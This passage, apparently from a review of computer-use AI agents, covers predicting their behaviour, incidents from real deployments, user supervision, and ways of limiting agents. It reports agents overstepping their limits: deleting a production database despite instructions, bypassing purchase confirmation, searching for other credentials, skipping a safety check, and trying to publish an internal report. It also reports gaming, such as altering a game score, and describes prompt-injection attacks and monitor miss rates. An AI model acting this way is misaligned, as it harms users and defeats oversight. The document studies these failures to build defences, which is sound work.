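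Some failures can't be predicted even from a nearly complete run. In the medical tasks, an agent questions a simulated patient and then gives a diagnosis. Gill and colleagues took runs that were complete except for the diagnosis and had the same model write that last step ten times. For the three main models, between 17 and 34 per cent of the runs led to a real mixture of right and wrong diagnoses. No predictor that uses only the interview could have exceeded an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95 on these runs. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, was much more consistent, and in 95 per cent of its runs the ten diagnoses were either all correct or all wrong.

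### Forecasting what an action will do

A world model predicts the next screen rather than the end of a run. The agent proposes several actions, the world model predicts the result of each, and the agent picks the action with the best predicted result.

*Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's version, which learned from recordings of agents at work in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Each example consisted of a screen, an action and the screen that followed, and GPT-5 wrote a short description of what had changed. One model learned to predict this description from the first screen and the action. An image editor then learned to draw the next screen from the description. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded accurate, brief descriptions.

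In one test of the descriptions, an agent chose its next action once from the real next screen and once from the forecast. With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, the two choices matched 56 per cent of the time. The forecasts raised the task scores of four agents by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points when the agents saw only the predicted image. When they also saw the predicted text, three of the four either scored clearly lower than with the image alone or lost most of the gain.

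Better forecasts might not help agents much. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed an agent the real results of its proposed actions instead of predicted ones. They saved the state of a virtual computer, carried out each proposed action, kept the screenshots and then restored the computer. With Qwen3-VL-32B and a limit of 50 steps, the agent completed 47.4 per cent of OSWorld tasks without foresight and 50.6 per cent when it could see two steps ahead. A written tutorial for each task alone raised the rate to 57.4 per cent, and adding two steps of perfect foresight to the tutorial raised it to 57.7 per cent.

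According to an AI-labelled analysis of 2,116 failed runs, the agents often misread the forecasts they were shown. The most common problem was thinking that a task was complete when it wasn't. The models came from a single family and had not been trained to use forecasts, so stronger models may gain more from them.

In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rank an agent's proposed actions directly, without forecasting the screen each would produce. This raised success on AndroidWorld, a test on Android phones, by 5.8 to 16.4 points and beat the methods that forecast screens.

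Forecasts helped more when they focused on likely failures. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, had a language model compare successful and failed runs of the same task, mark where the failed run went wrong and describe the risk. They trained a world model on these examples to warn the agent only when it predicted a likely failure, then used reinforcement learning to adapt the warnings to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 54.6 to 78.9 per cent in a text-based science simulation and from 72.7 to 80.4 per cent on a set of web tasks.

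This is compatible with the finding that early signs of failure are weak, because a warning can raise the success rate without identifying the runs that would have failed. Anyone who knows the common traps in an application can give useful advice on every run, much as a tutorial does.

### Looking further ahead

Forecasts get worse quickly as they extend further ahead. In *Imagine to Act*, Ning, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a model that draws successive phone screens, each based on the last, to produce practice material for agents. Its quality score fell from 70.7 for one step to 48.8 for ten, and the share of imagined runs in which every step was valid fell from 84.6 to 9.3 per cent. That is about half the 19 per cent expected if each step independently had an 84.6 per cent chance of being valid, which suggests that mistakes in the imagined screens lead to further mistakes.

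Predicted screens can look believable despite this decline. *GUI-CC* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave world models a real phone screen and a recorded series of actions, then had them predict each later screen from their own previous prediction. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the best overall result, scored 99.6 out of 100 for producing usable screens but only 16.4 for progress through the recorded actions. In some runs, the predictions drifted into the wrong app or lost a setting the user had saved. About a third of failures came from accumulated errors, and about 42 per cent from missing knowledge of the app.

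Screenshots also leave out information that forecasts need. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) lists several phone world models that predict the next screen from only the current screen and the action. Such a model has no record of what the user saved three screens ago. Opus 4.7 scored 65.0 on one measure of consistency when it was also given the history, and 46.9 when it wasn't.

Forecasting a few steps ahead seems to be most useful. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues compared forecasts of the next observation, of events up to the next subgoal, and of the whole remaining run. Forecasts up to the next subgoal worked best on both benchmarks. On the web tasks, forecasting the whole remaining run lowered the success rate to 71.1 per cent, slightly below the rate with no forecast.

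### Can people predict an agent?

There seems to be almost no research on how well people can predict what a computer-use agent will do, although users make such predictions informally whenever they decide to leave one unattended. The closest experiment, in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), used simple characters that move around a grid according to a script. Participants watched three example runs and the beginning of a fourth, then predicted the character's next five steps.

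The same design could work with recorded screens. Since nobody can foresee an agent's random choices, a fair test would compare people's guesses with how often the agent takes each action over many runs from the same screen. People could also predict the agent's route, its success and any side effects separately, since a person may be good at predicting one and bad at predicting another.

### Estimating rare behaviour

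Predicting a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder, would take thousands of runs with ordinary testing. OpenAI estimates how common a behaviour will be by simulating realistic use, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that these estimates lose precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

One way round the problem is to make the behaviour more common and then correct for having done so. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering a model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version of it. The researchers sample n answers from the unsafe version and estimate the original model's chance of a harmful answer as

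p ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ × P(yᵢ) / Q(yᵢ)

Here hᵢ is 1 if answer yᵢ is harmful and 0 if it isn't, P is the probability that the original model would give that answer, and Q is the probability that the unsafe version would. Suppose 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and the unsafe version was a thousand times more likely than the original to give each of them. The estimate is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, a tester who sampled 500 answers from the original model instead would see no harmful ones about 95 per cent of the time.

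*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) deals with variation between requests. It estimates how likely each request in a small sample is to produce the behaviour, then extrapolates from the riskiest ones to the highest risk expected among a much larger number of requests. It also estimates the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once in that larger set, which can be high even when the risk from each request is small. If each of 100,000 requests carries a risk of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one incident is 63 per cent.

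Both methods deal with single requests, and a whole run is much harder to predict. A tester who uses an unsafe version of the agent has to multiply together the corrections for every turn. If that version is twice as likely as the original to choose each action, the correction after 20 turns is about a million, and a few unusual runs can dominate the estimate. The unsafe version also reaches screens that the original would seldom reach, so the tester needs a working copy of the software that responds to whatever the agent does. Extrapolating from the riskiest requests doesn't require an unsafe version, but it assumes that the sample resembles later use. A planted instruction on a page that nobody had tested would break that assumption.

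## Evidence from agents in use: incidents, usage records and user reports

Agents in daily use complete far more runs than any test includes, so an accident that happens once in 100,000 runs will probably happen first during daily use. But nobody grades most of these runs, so outsiders learn of an accident only if somebody notices and reports it, and they seldom learn how many similar runs went well.

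### Two accidents in 2025

Rabanser and colleagues cite two cases from 2025 as reasons to study reliability. An AI assistant from Replit, a service for building and running software, deleted a production database, the live one that an application depends on, although its instructions forbade this. OpenAI's Operator bypassed the user confirmation step and made an unauthorised purchase.

In both cases the agent did something that a limit was meant to prevent. Replit's assistant had instructions not to delete the database, but it had the access to do so. Operator could evidently complete an order without the user's approval, so the confirmation step probably depended at least partly on the agent's own behaviour.

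Both agents had seemed capable in internal assessments, which is easy to understand if the errors were too rare for ordinary testing to catch.

The two cases are a good reason to keep backups, but they don't show how often such accidents happen. A news story about one deleted database would read the same whether the assistant did this once in a thousand runs or once in ten million.

### Agents that went further than the user meant

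Anthropic has described some of its own incidents in more detail. They involve Claude Code, a coding agent that mostly types commands instead of clicking but runs the same observe-act loop. None of the cases below required an attacker.

The first four rows of the table come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapts them from an internal incident log, so the details may differ from the real events. The last row comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

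| Task | What the agent saw | What it did next | What the user had not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code) | A list of the branches on the shared server | Picked out those that fitted a pattern and issued a command to delete them | Whether to delete shared branches or only the user's own copies |
| "Cancel my job" | The jobs on a shared group of computers | Chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | Which job it was, and whether it belonged to someone else |
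| A task that needed a login | A message that the login had failed | Searched settings files for other credentials | Whether it could use credentials meant for other work |
| Putting new software into service | A failed safety check | Tried again with an option that skips the check | Whether it could skip the check |
| Storing a report on an internal drive | A failed upload | Tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site | Whether the report could leave the company |

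In the first two cases, the agent guessed at details missing from the request. In the other three, it met an error message and looked for another way to reach the goal. Users welcome this behaviour when it gets the agent past a cookie banner or a rejected date, but it becomes dangerous when somebody put the obstacle there on purpose. Users can try to foresee this kind of side effect by considering what the agent might try if the obvious method fails.

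Anthropic blames most such incidents on "overeager" behaviour, in which the model understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve of. It treats honest mistakes, such as believing that a shared resource exists only for testing, as a separate cause. Either cause could explain the cancelled job.

Some near misses were large. In one long session, Claude tried to stop programs across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another case, an employee wanted read-only access to billing data, but Claude chose a role with full control of the account. According to Anthropic, an automatic check stopped both actions before they took effect.

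Both accounts promote that automatic check, so Anthropic had a reason to choose incidents that the check can stop. The company also gathered 52 real overeager actions for testing. These came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it, so the collection excludes actions that nobody noticed.

### Rates with a missing denominator

A few published figures are closer to a rate of incidents. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, the automatic check has blocked at least one action in about 10 per cent of Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026. Some of those actions were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often something nearly went wrong.

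Anthropic also had a model re-examine sessions from May and June that its safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4 per cent of those where the automatic check decided. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Calculating rates for all sessions would also require knowing what share of sessions the system flags and how many harmful ones it misses.

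Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface for developers. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is about 8,000 actions. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic can't rule out that some of the actions were simulated, because it can't see what happens in its customers' systems.

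### How long agents work alone

The same study timed each stretch of work by Claude Code, from when it started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

The increase was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic suspects that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work.

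Use inside AI companies is much heavier. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had agents running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. In one week, 28.6 per cent of users at OpenAI at some point ran five or more agents at once, while 67.4 per cent of business customers never ran more than one.

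These figures measure how long agents were active, including any time the user was watching. But nobody can follow five agents step by step, so anyone running that many must rely on checking the results. OpenAI's employees also have unlimited use and know the models well, and Johnston and colleagues warn that they don't represent a typical organisation.

### How users supervise, and how experience changes it

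People who have used Claude Code for longer approve fewer actions one by one, but interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. Users with about ten sessions interrupt 5 per cent of its stretches of work, while experienced users interrupt around 9 per cent.

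Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. New users can refuse an action they dislike at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, and people who had bad experiences early on may have stopped using it, which would leave more trusting users in the data.

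Agents stop themselves too. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The reasons differ:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct it or add technical information | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
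| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of interruptions were corrections, so the interruption rate is a poor measure of how often the agent went wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that asks questions often may not be asking them at the right moments.

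People seem to supervise agents less closely on difficult tasks than on easy ones. On the public developer interface, 87 per cent of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent for highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes tedious when a task has hundreds of them, but mistakes are also most likely on these tasks.

Later figures suggest that many approvals are a formality. Users accept 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission to act, but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. The high approval rate is partly to be expected, since most single commands are routine. People may also find a plan easier to judge than a single command, because it describes the intended steps in ordinary language. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

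In August, Anthropic made the automatic check the default on most individual and team plans, so the early figures on manual approval are for a product that has since changed. They also come from one company, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls on its developer interface. People who use agents for other tasks, such as booking travel, may supervise them quite differently.

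*SWE-chat* (2026), a published collection of real coding sessions, provides evidence from outside the companies. Its September edition covers 707 software projects and distinguishes between users correcting the agent, rejecting its work, and reporting that the result is broken. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting even after the user corrected it, because it never checked its assumption before editing.

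### Two agents side by side

Usage records show when people step in, but not which agent they would have preferred. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected users' preferences between agents that operate a full desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Users wrote their own tasks and could upload files or open websites first. Two anonymous agents then attempted each task on identical virtual computers. The user watched both recordings, judged whether each result was correct, and chose the better agent or declared a tie. Users could also mark single steps with a thumbs up or down, but this was optional, so the marks come only from users who chose to give them.

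After filtering, the study had 2,201 votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents. It turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength β and sets the chance that agent A beats agent B at

exp(β_A) / (exp(β_A) + exp(β_B))

The published scores rescale these strengths so that a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons, leaving ties aside.

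| Agent | Score | Results that users judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1064 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 41.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 34.3% |

All of these agents date from 2024 and 2025, so their success rates are weak evidence about current products, but comparing them with benchmark results is still useful. CoAct-1, which can write code and call tools as well as click, had completed 60.1 per cent of tasks on OSWorld-Verified. Its success rate was much lower here, although it received only 110 votes. Real users wrote short requests, about 17 words on average, and often left out details such as where a file was. CoAct-1 also tended to use a coding tool when clicking would have worked better.

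Correct results mattered most to users. When two agents both succeeded, people showed no consistent preference for the one that was faster or took fewer steps. In open-ended tasks, they sometimes preferred an agent that failed but had understood the request, made progress or tried to fix its mistakes.

Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than agents that asked none or many. This may be because better agents ask better questions. Wang and colleagues single out Claude Sonnet 4 and Operator, two of the four highest-ranked agents, for asking questions well. But the result also fits the earlier experiments in which clearer instructions made agents more reliable.

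Users could judge only what they saw, and the screen recording didn't show some of the failures in CoAct-1's tool calls. To measure agreement, the researchers had three annotators label each of 100 runs. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.78 for correctness and 0.68 for safety, so the annotators agreed somewhat less about whether an agent had behaved safely than about whether it had done the job.

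### What people worry about

Unreliability was also the most frequent concern about AI when Anthropic asked more than 80,000 people around the world directly, in a study cited by Rabanser and colleagues. The category covered invented facts, other inaccuracies and the work of checking for them.

The study was about AI in general, and many participants may have had chatbots in mind. A person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, whereas an agent may have sent an email before anyone reads it. The finding shows that users value predictability, but not whether they consider computer-use agents more or less reliable than other AI products.

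### Is computer use solved?

Users disagree about how well current agents work. In *Computer Using AI is Solved*, Furze (2026), an author and consultant, judges that computer use by AI is mostly solved after the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Furze regularly has Claude manage parts of a website, update course materials and do business administration in a browser.

Other satisfied users describe similar errands. In *three ways codex can use a computer* (2026), a user left Codex to get a refund through Amazon's support chat, took a shower, and came back to find it done. That user calls operating the screen "usually the slowest" option and uses a narrower tool whenever one can finish the job. *On Computer Use* (2026) describes a user who, while driving, asked an agent whether a tour still had places.

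Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026) presents the opposite view, calling agents "unreliable, slow and expensive" for tasks such as filing taxes in a government portal, fixing a text document and testing a website. It cites agents' low strict scores on OSWorld 2.0 at the time.

Steelman Labs' main complaint is that agents avoid the interface. In one test, GPT-5.5 read a website's code, found the internal address that receives bookings and sent its hotel suite reservation there directly. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to change a game's stored score instead of playing. Steelman Labs argues that agents do this because they are bad at clicking, and that a larger model won't help. It proposes a separate, faster model for mouse and keyboard control.

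The company has an interest in this conclusion because it is building such a model. Its evidence is also dated, because newer models score much higher on OSWorld 2.0. The company says that agents bypassed the interface in most tasks, whereas XLANG Lab's own analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 found that they did so in about a third. The leading models also now click accurately, as the labels in OSWorld-Pro showed.

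Computer-use agents have improved greatly since the first products. In an early test by Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, Operator needed more than 30 minutes and several interventions to fill a grocery basket with 16 items. Doing it by hand took less than four minutes.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Furze knows what the website should look like and can correct it, it is easy to see whether the refund has arrived, and a wrong answer about the tour does little harm. Suppose an agent gets nine jobs in ten right. Someone who gives it ten small jobs a day has one to repair and may still save hours, but the same agent would get one tax return in ten wrong, and the taxpayer might not find out for months.

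"Solved" can also mean only that the agent finished the task, regardless of side effects. Furze notes that running agents on people's own machines, outside a sealed test environment, has caused many problems, including recent "rogue AI" incidents.

Satisfied users may also have had failures that they never noticed, such as a hotel receipt filed under the wrong date.

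## Tests of ways to limit what an agent can do

Nobody can predict which clicks an agent will make while filing a hotel receipt, but its owner can make sure that none of them spends money by giving it no access to a payment card or account. A limit like this rules out an action on every course the run could take, not just the likely one that a forecast gives.

Permissions change how the computer responds to an action (T in the decision process). An agent without the right to delete files may still try to delete one, but the attempt will fail. Instructions and training change how the agent chooses actions (π), so they can make a harmful action less likely but seldom impossible, as Replit's deleted database showed.

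### Limits outside the model

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) advise describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but restricting its access as if it were untrusted software. The table applies this advice to the hotel receipt.

| Limit | How it works | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The agent signs in as itself, not as the user | Changes to accounts and files that only the user can open | Mistakes in anything the user shares with it |
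| Minimal permissions | The account can read one mail folder and save draft claims, but can't submit or delete | Deleted emails; a duplicate claim that gets paid | Duplicate drafts, or a draft with the wrong date |
| List of allowed sites | The harness blocks every address except the mail and expense systems | Uploading the receipt to an unfamiliar website | Misuse of the two allowed systems |
| Spending limit | The payment service refuses anything above a total | A loss above that total | Wrong purchases below it |
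| Step limit | The harness ends the run after a set number of actions | Endless clicking on a form that won't save | Harm in the first few steps; a half-finished claim |
| Isolated machine | The agent works on a virtual computer that holds only what it needs | Damage to the user's own computer | Anything it does in the online expense system |
| Snapshot | The system stores a copy of its state before the run | Permanent loss of whatever the copy includes | Emails already sent and data that others have already read |

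None of these limits stops the agent from entering 3 April instead of 4 March, because filing the receipt requires permission to enter a date. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, found the same weakness in practice. Several participants described agents that did more than expected without leaving the workspace they had been given.

Limits of this kind also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. For step limits, the reduction depends on how close the limit is to the number of steps the job needs. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld with a limit of 15 steps, and it completed 37.7 per cent of tasks. The published figure with 50 steps is 58.1 per cent, and they attribute the gap to the lower limit. But a higher limit didn't help GPT-5.5 on the long tasks of OSWorld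 2.0. A limit triggered by repetition can stop stuck runs earlier without hurting normal ones. In Dubey (2026), *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a program that looked for loops ended all five stuck runs at step 10, when they would otherwise have continued to step 30.

Isolation has the best record against planted instructions, as the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment showed. Its main drawback is that somebody has to configure each new capability, which is why Anthropic describes it as safe but high-maintenance. A list of allowed sites gives weaker protection, because many sites an agent needs also carry text written by strangers, such as forum posts, comments and emails.

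### Do people read confirmation prompts?

A harness can pause before an irreversible action, show it to the user and continue only if the user agrees. How well this limits the agent depends on how carefully the user checks each action.

Anthropic tested that attention in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught six that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

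The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the experiment didn't measure how many harmless commands the check blocks. But the gap is very large, and users describe the same habit. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they choose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

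Uninformative approval prompts are part of the reason user review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

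Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether better prompts help in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

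Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
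| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance, because its 95 per cent interval runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long to answer as with the simplest. Real users would probably do worse, because they rarely see an unsafe request and have less reason to stay alert.

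### Rules that users write in advance

People who get tired of permission prompts could instead decide once, before the agent starts, what it may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared this approach with two other designs. In the study, 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

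Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones. When a model handled routine actions and participants decided on the rest, they blocked 53.9 per cent. Those who wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, blocked only about 40 per cent. All three groups allowed nearly all the actions the task required.

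The rules failed mainly because 81 per cent of them were set to "ask", and people then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. When asked whether the agent could read private messages, 74 per cent of people using their own rules said yes, compared with 35 per cent of those asked to approve every action. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered.

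Part of the difference may come from the sample, because Yan assigned the last recruits only to the group that wrote rules. Some participants may also have wanted the extra help. A traveller might be glad, for example, if an agent added $12 of unrequested travel insurance. Still, a rule that requires the agent to ask the user is no more effective than the prompt the user sees.

### Programs that check every action

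An automatic check has to work out what an action will do. Yan had a language model use each tool's name and description to sort it by its consequences, such as spending or deleting. In simulations of a "never" rule, the check let through 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked, and it blocked 4 per cent of the tools it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user changed these figures to 11 and 7 per cent. Yan concludes that the method isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

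Hossain and colleagues' program follows the data instead. It records which files and messages the agent reads, and whenever the agent writes a new file, it lists everything the agent used as a possible source of that file. Before the agent sends the file anywhere, the program compares this history with the user's original restriction. It blocks the action if the restriction forbids it or the history is incomplete. The program detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. For one agent, it cut the share of unsafe actions carried out from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent, though the agent also completed slightly fewer harmless tasks. The program can't protect against side effects it doesn't record or ambiguously worded restrictions.

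Checks also have to deal with an agent's persistence. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another path after a refusal. This can lead to riskier actions, as when Claude tried a public code-sharing site after the failed upload. In Anthropic's product, Claude may try a safer method after a block, but the harness returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The check is designed never to approve one category of actions, which includes sending secrets outside the company.

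The check is itself a model and can make mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions. The check missed 12 per cent of these attacks at first, and 7 per cent after Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen it. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't measure the miss rate in ordinary use.

### Plans fixed before the agent reads the screen

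Planted instructions work because the model that chooses the actions also reads the page. Foerster and colleagues separate the two jobs. A planning model is given only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task, with branches for whatever the screen might show. A second model reads the screen and supplies the details the program needs, such as whether there is a cookie banner and where its button is. Text on a page can affect those details, but it can't add an action to the program.

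The plan has to cover every obstacle in advance. For the hotel receipt, the planner would have to write one branch for the cookie banner and another for a rejected date before either appeared. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan never ran.

Foerster and colleagues report that the method keeps up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the protected agent solved 57 per cent when given five attempts at each and 28 per cent when given one. The comparison is a little unfair, because unprotected Claude would probably not have solved all 109 tasks a second time either.

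A fixed plan also makes the agent easier to predict, because a person can read every route it could take before it runs, which is impossible with the ordinary loop. But plans for the same task had very little in common. The average similarity between two plans was 0.04, where 1 means identical, so the user can't predict the route from the request alone.

An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan included closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped only some versions of this attack.

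### Planning with part of the screen hidden

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes a system in which the planner sees part of the screen and chooses one action at a time. The system first hides the web page or document, then uncovers the parts that only the site's operator can change, such as menus and buttons. A separate model reads the hidden parts and can return a value, such as an email address. The planner can't see that value or use it in an important action until it passes a check against a source that an attacker can't influence, such as the user's contact list.

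The table compares this system with an ordinary agent and with Foerster and colleagues' design. Each cell gives two percentages, the first with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner and the second with GPT-5.6 Luna. The attack figures for Qwen count a task if the agent failed to resist the attack in any of three runs, while GPT-5.6 Luna had one run per task.

| Measure | Ordinary agent | Whole plan first | Partly hidden screen |
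|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that claim to be a necessary step of the task | 46.2 / 38.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Attacks that swap in a false value | 43.6 / 38.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Tasks completed despite the first kind of attack | 95.4 / 98.5 | 18.5 / 27.7 | 86.2 / 81.5 |
| Harmless OSWorld tasks completed | 58.3 / 58.3 | 8.3 / 8.3 | 30.6 / 38.9 |

Hiding part of the screen reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent could do by between a third and a half, though there were only 36 such tasks. One reason is that the system hides too much. In a test on 160 screens, it hid all of the strangers' free text, but also between 62 and 77 per cent of the harmless elements. The system used about four times as many tokens as the ordinary agent, even after reusing stored text where possible.

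Some tasks are impossible under these rules. For example, an agent can't buy a used laptop in good condition if the seller's description is the only evidence of its condition. The system also doesn't protect private information, so the agent could still post it on a public forum. *Secure-CUA* (2026) takes a similar approach, fixing the rule for choosing the next action before the agent reads any untrusted text. The text can then supply values to that rule but can't change it.

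Whether these limits are worth the lost tasks depends on how well the newest models resist attacks without them. Seip and colleagues tried ten of their hardest attacks on Claude Opus 5 with its standard safeguards. It resisted all ten and completed all ten tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 sent a sales report to an impostor and fell for a similar email in another task. Ten successes are encouraging but too few to rule out occasional failures, whereas a separated planner never receives the attacker's text.

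### When stepping in makes things worse

Even if a monitor could recognise failing runs, which early monitors mostly can't, interrupting them might not help. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the effect on the success rate as

change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

An intervention helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d), where p is the share of runs that fail without it, r is the share of those runs that it makes succeed, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it makes fail.

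A small model trained to predict failure reached an AUROC of 0.94. That score comes from comparing runs of different tasks, so it may partly reflect task difficulty. When the model predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its history. On questions that require facts from several articles, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64.0 per cent to at most 38.5 per cent. The success rates of two other models changed little or fell slightly.

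The same method helped a little where agents nearly always failed. In a text-based household game, Qwen3-8B failed about 89 per cent of the time in a 50-task trial. The intervention turned 12 per cent of the failures into successes and 56 per cent of the successes into failures. At those rates, it would help only an agent that failed more than 82 per cent of the time. The formula predicts a gain of 4.5 percentage points here, and the largest gain in the trial was 4.7. If the same rates applied to an agent that failed only 30 per cent of the time, intervening would lower its success rate by 36 percentage points.

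Dubey got better results by stepping in only when a program could prove that something was wrong. The agents collected figures with simulated tools and reported a total. The program recalculated the total from the tool results and checked whether the agent had made every required call. These checks caught 96 per cent of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 correct runs. On 120 new runs, they caught 93 per cent of failures, again with no false alarms.

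To repair a run, the harness returned the agent to the last step at which it had gathered information and let it continue. Retrying alone rescued 16 per cent of the failed runs. Telling the agent which check had failed rescued 45 per cent and raised overall success from 52 to 73 per cent. Also giving it the right total didn't help further. The checks never interrupted a correct run, so d, in Vasudev and colleagues' terms, was zero.

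The models were small, and their task had an answer that a program could recalculate. Dubey points out that no check of this kind can detect a wrong value that looks plausible, such as 3 April in a date field. If the fault is in the tool, trying again produces the same fault. A computer-use agent also needs a snapshot of the computer to go back to, and restoring the snapshot doesn't undo actions such as sending an email.

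### Training an agent to be consistent

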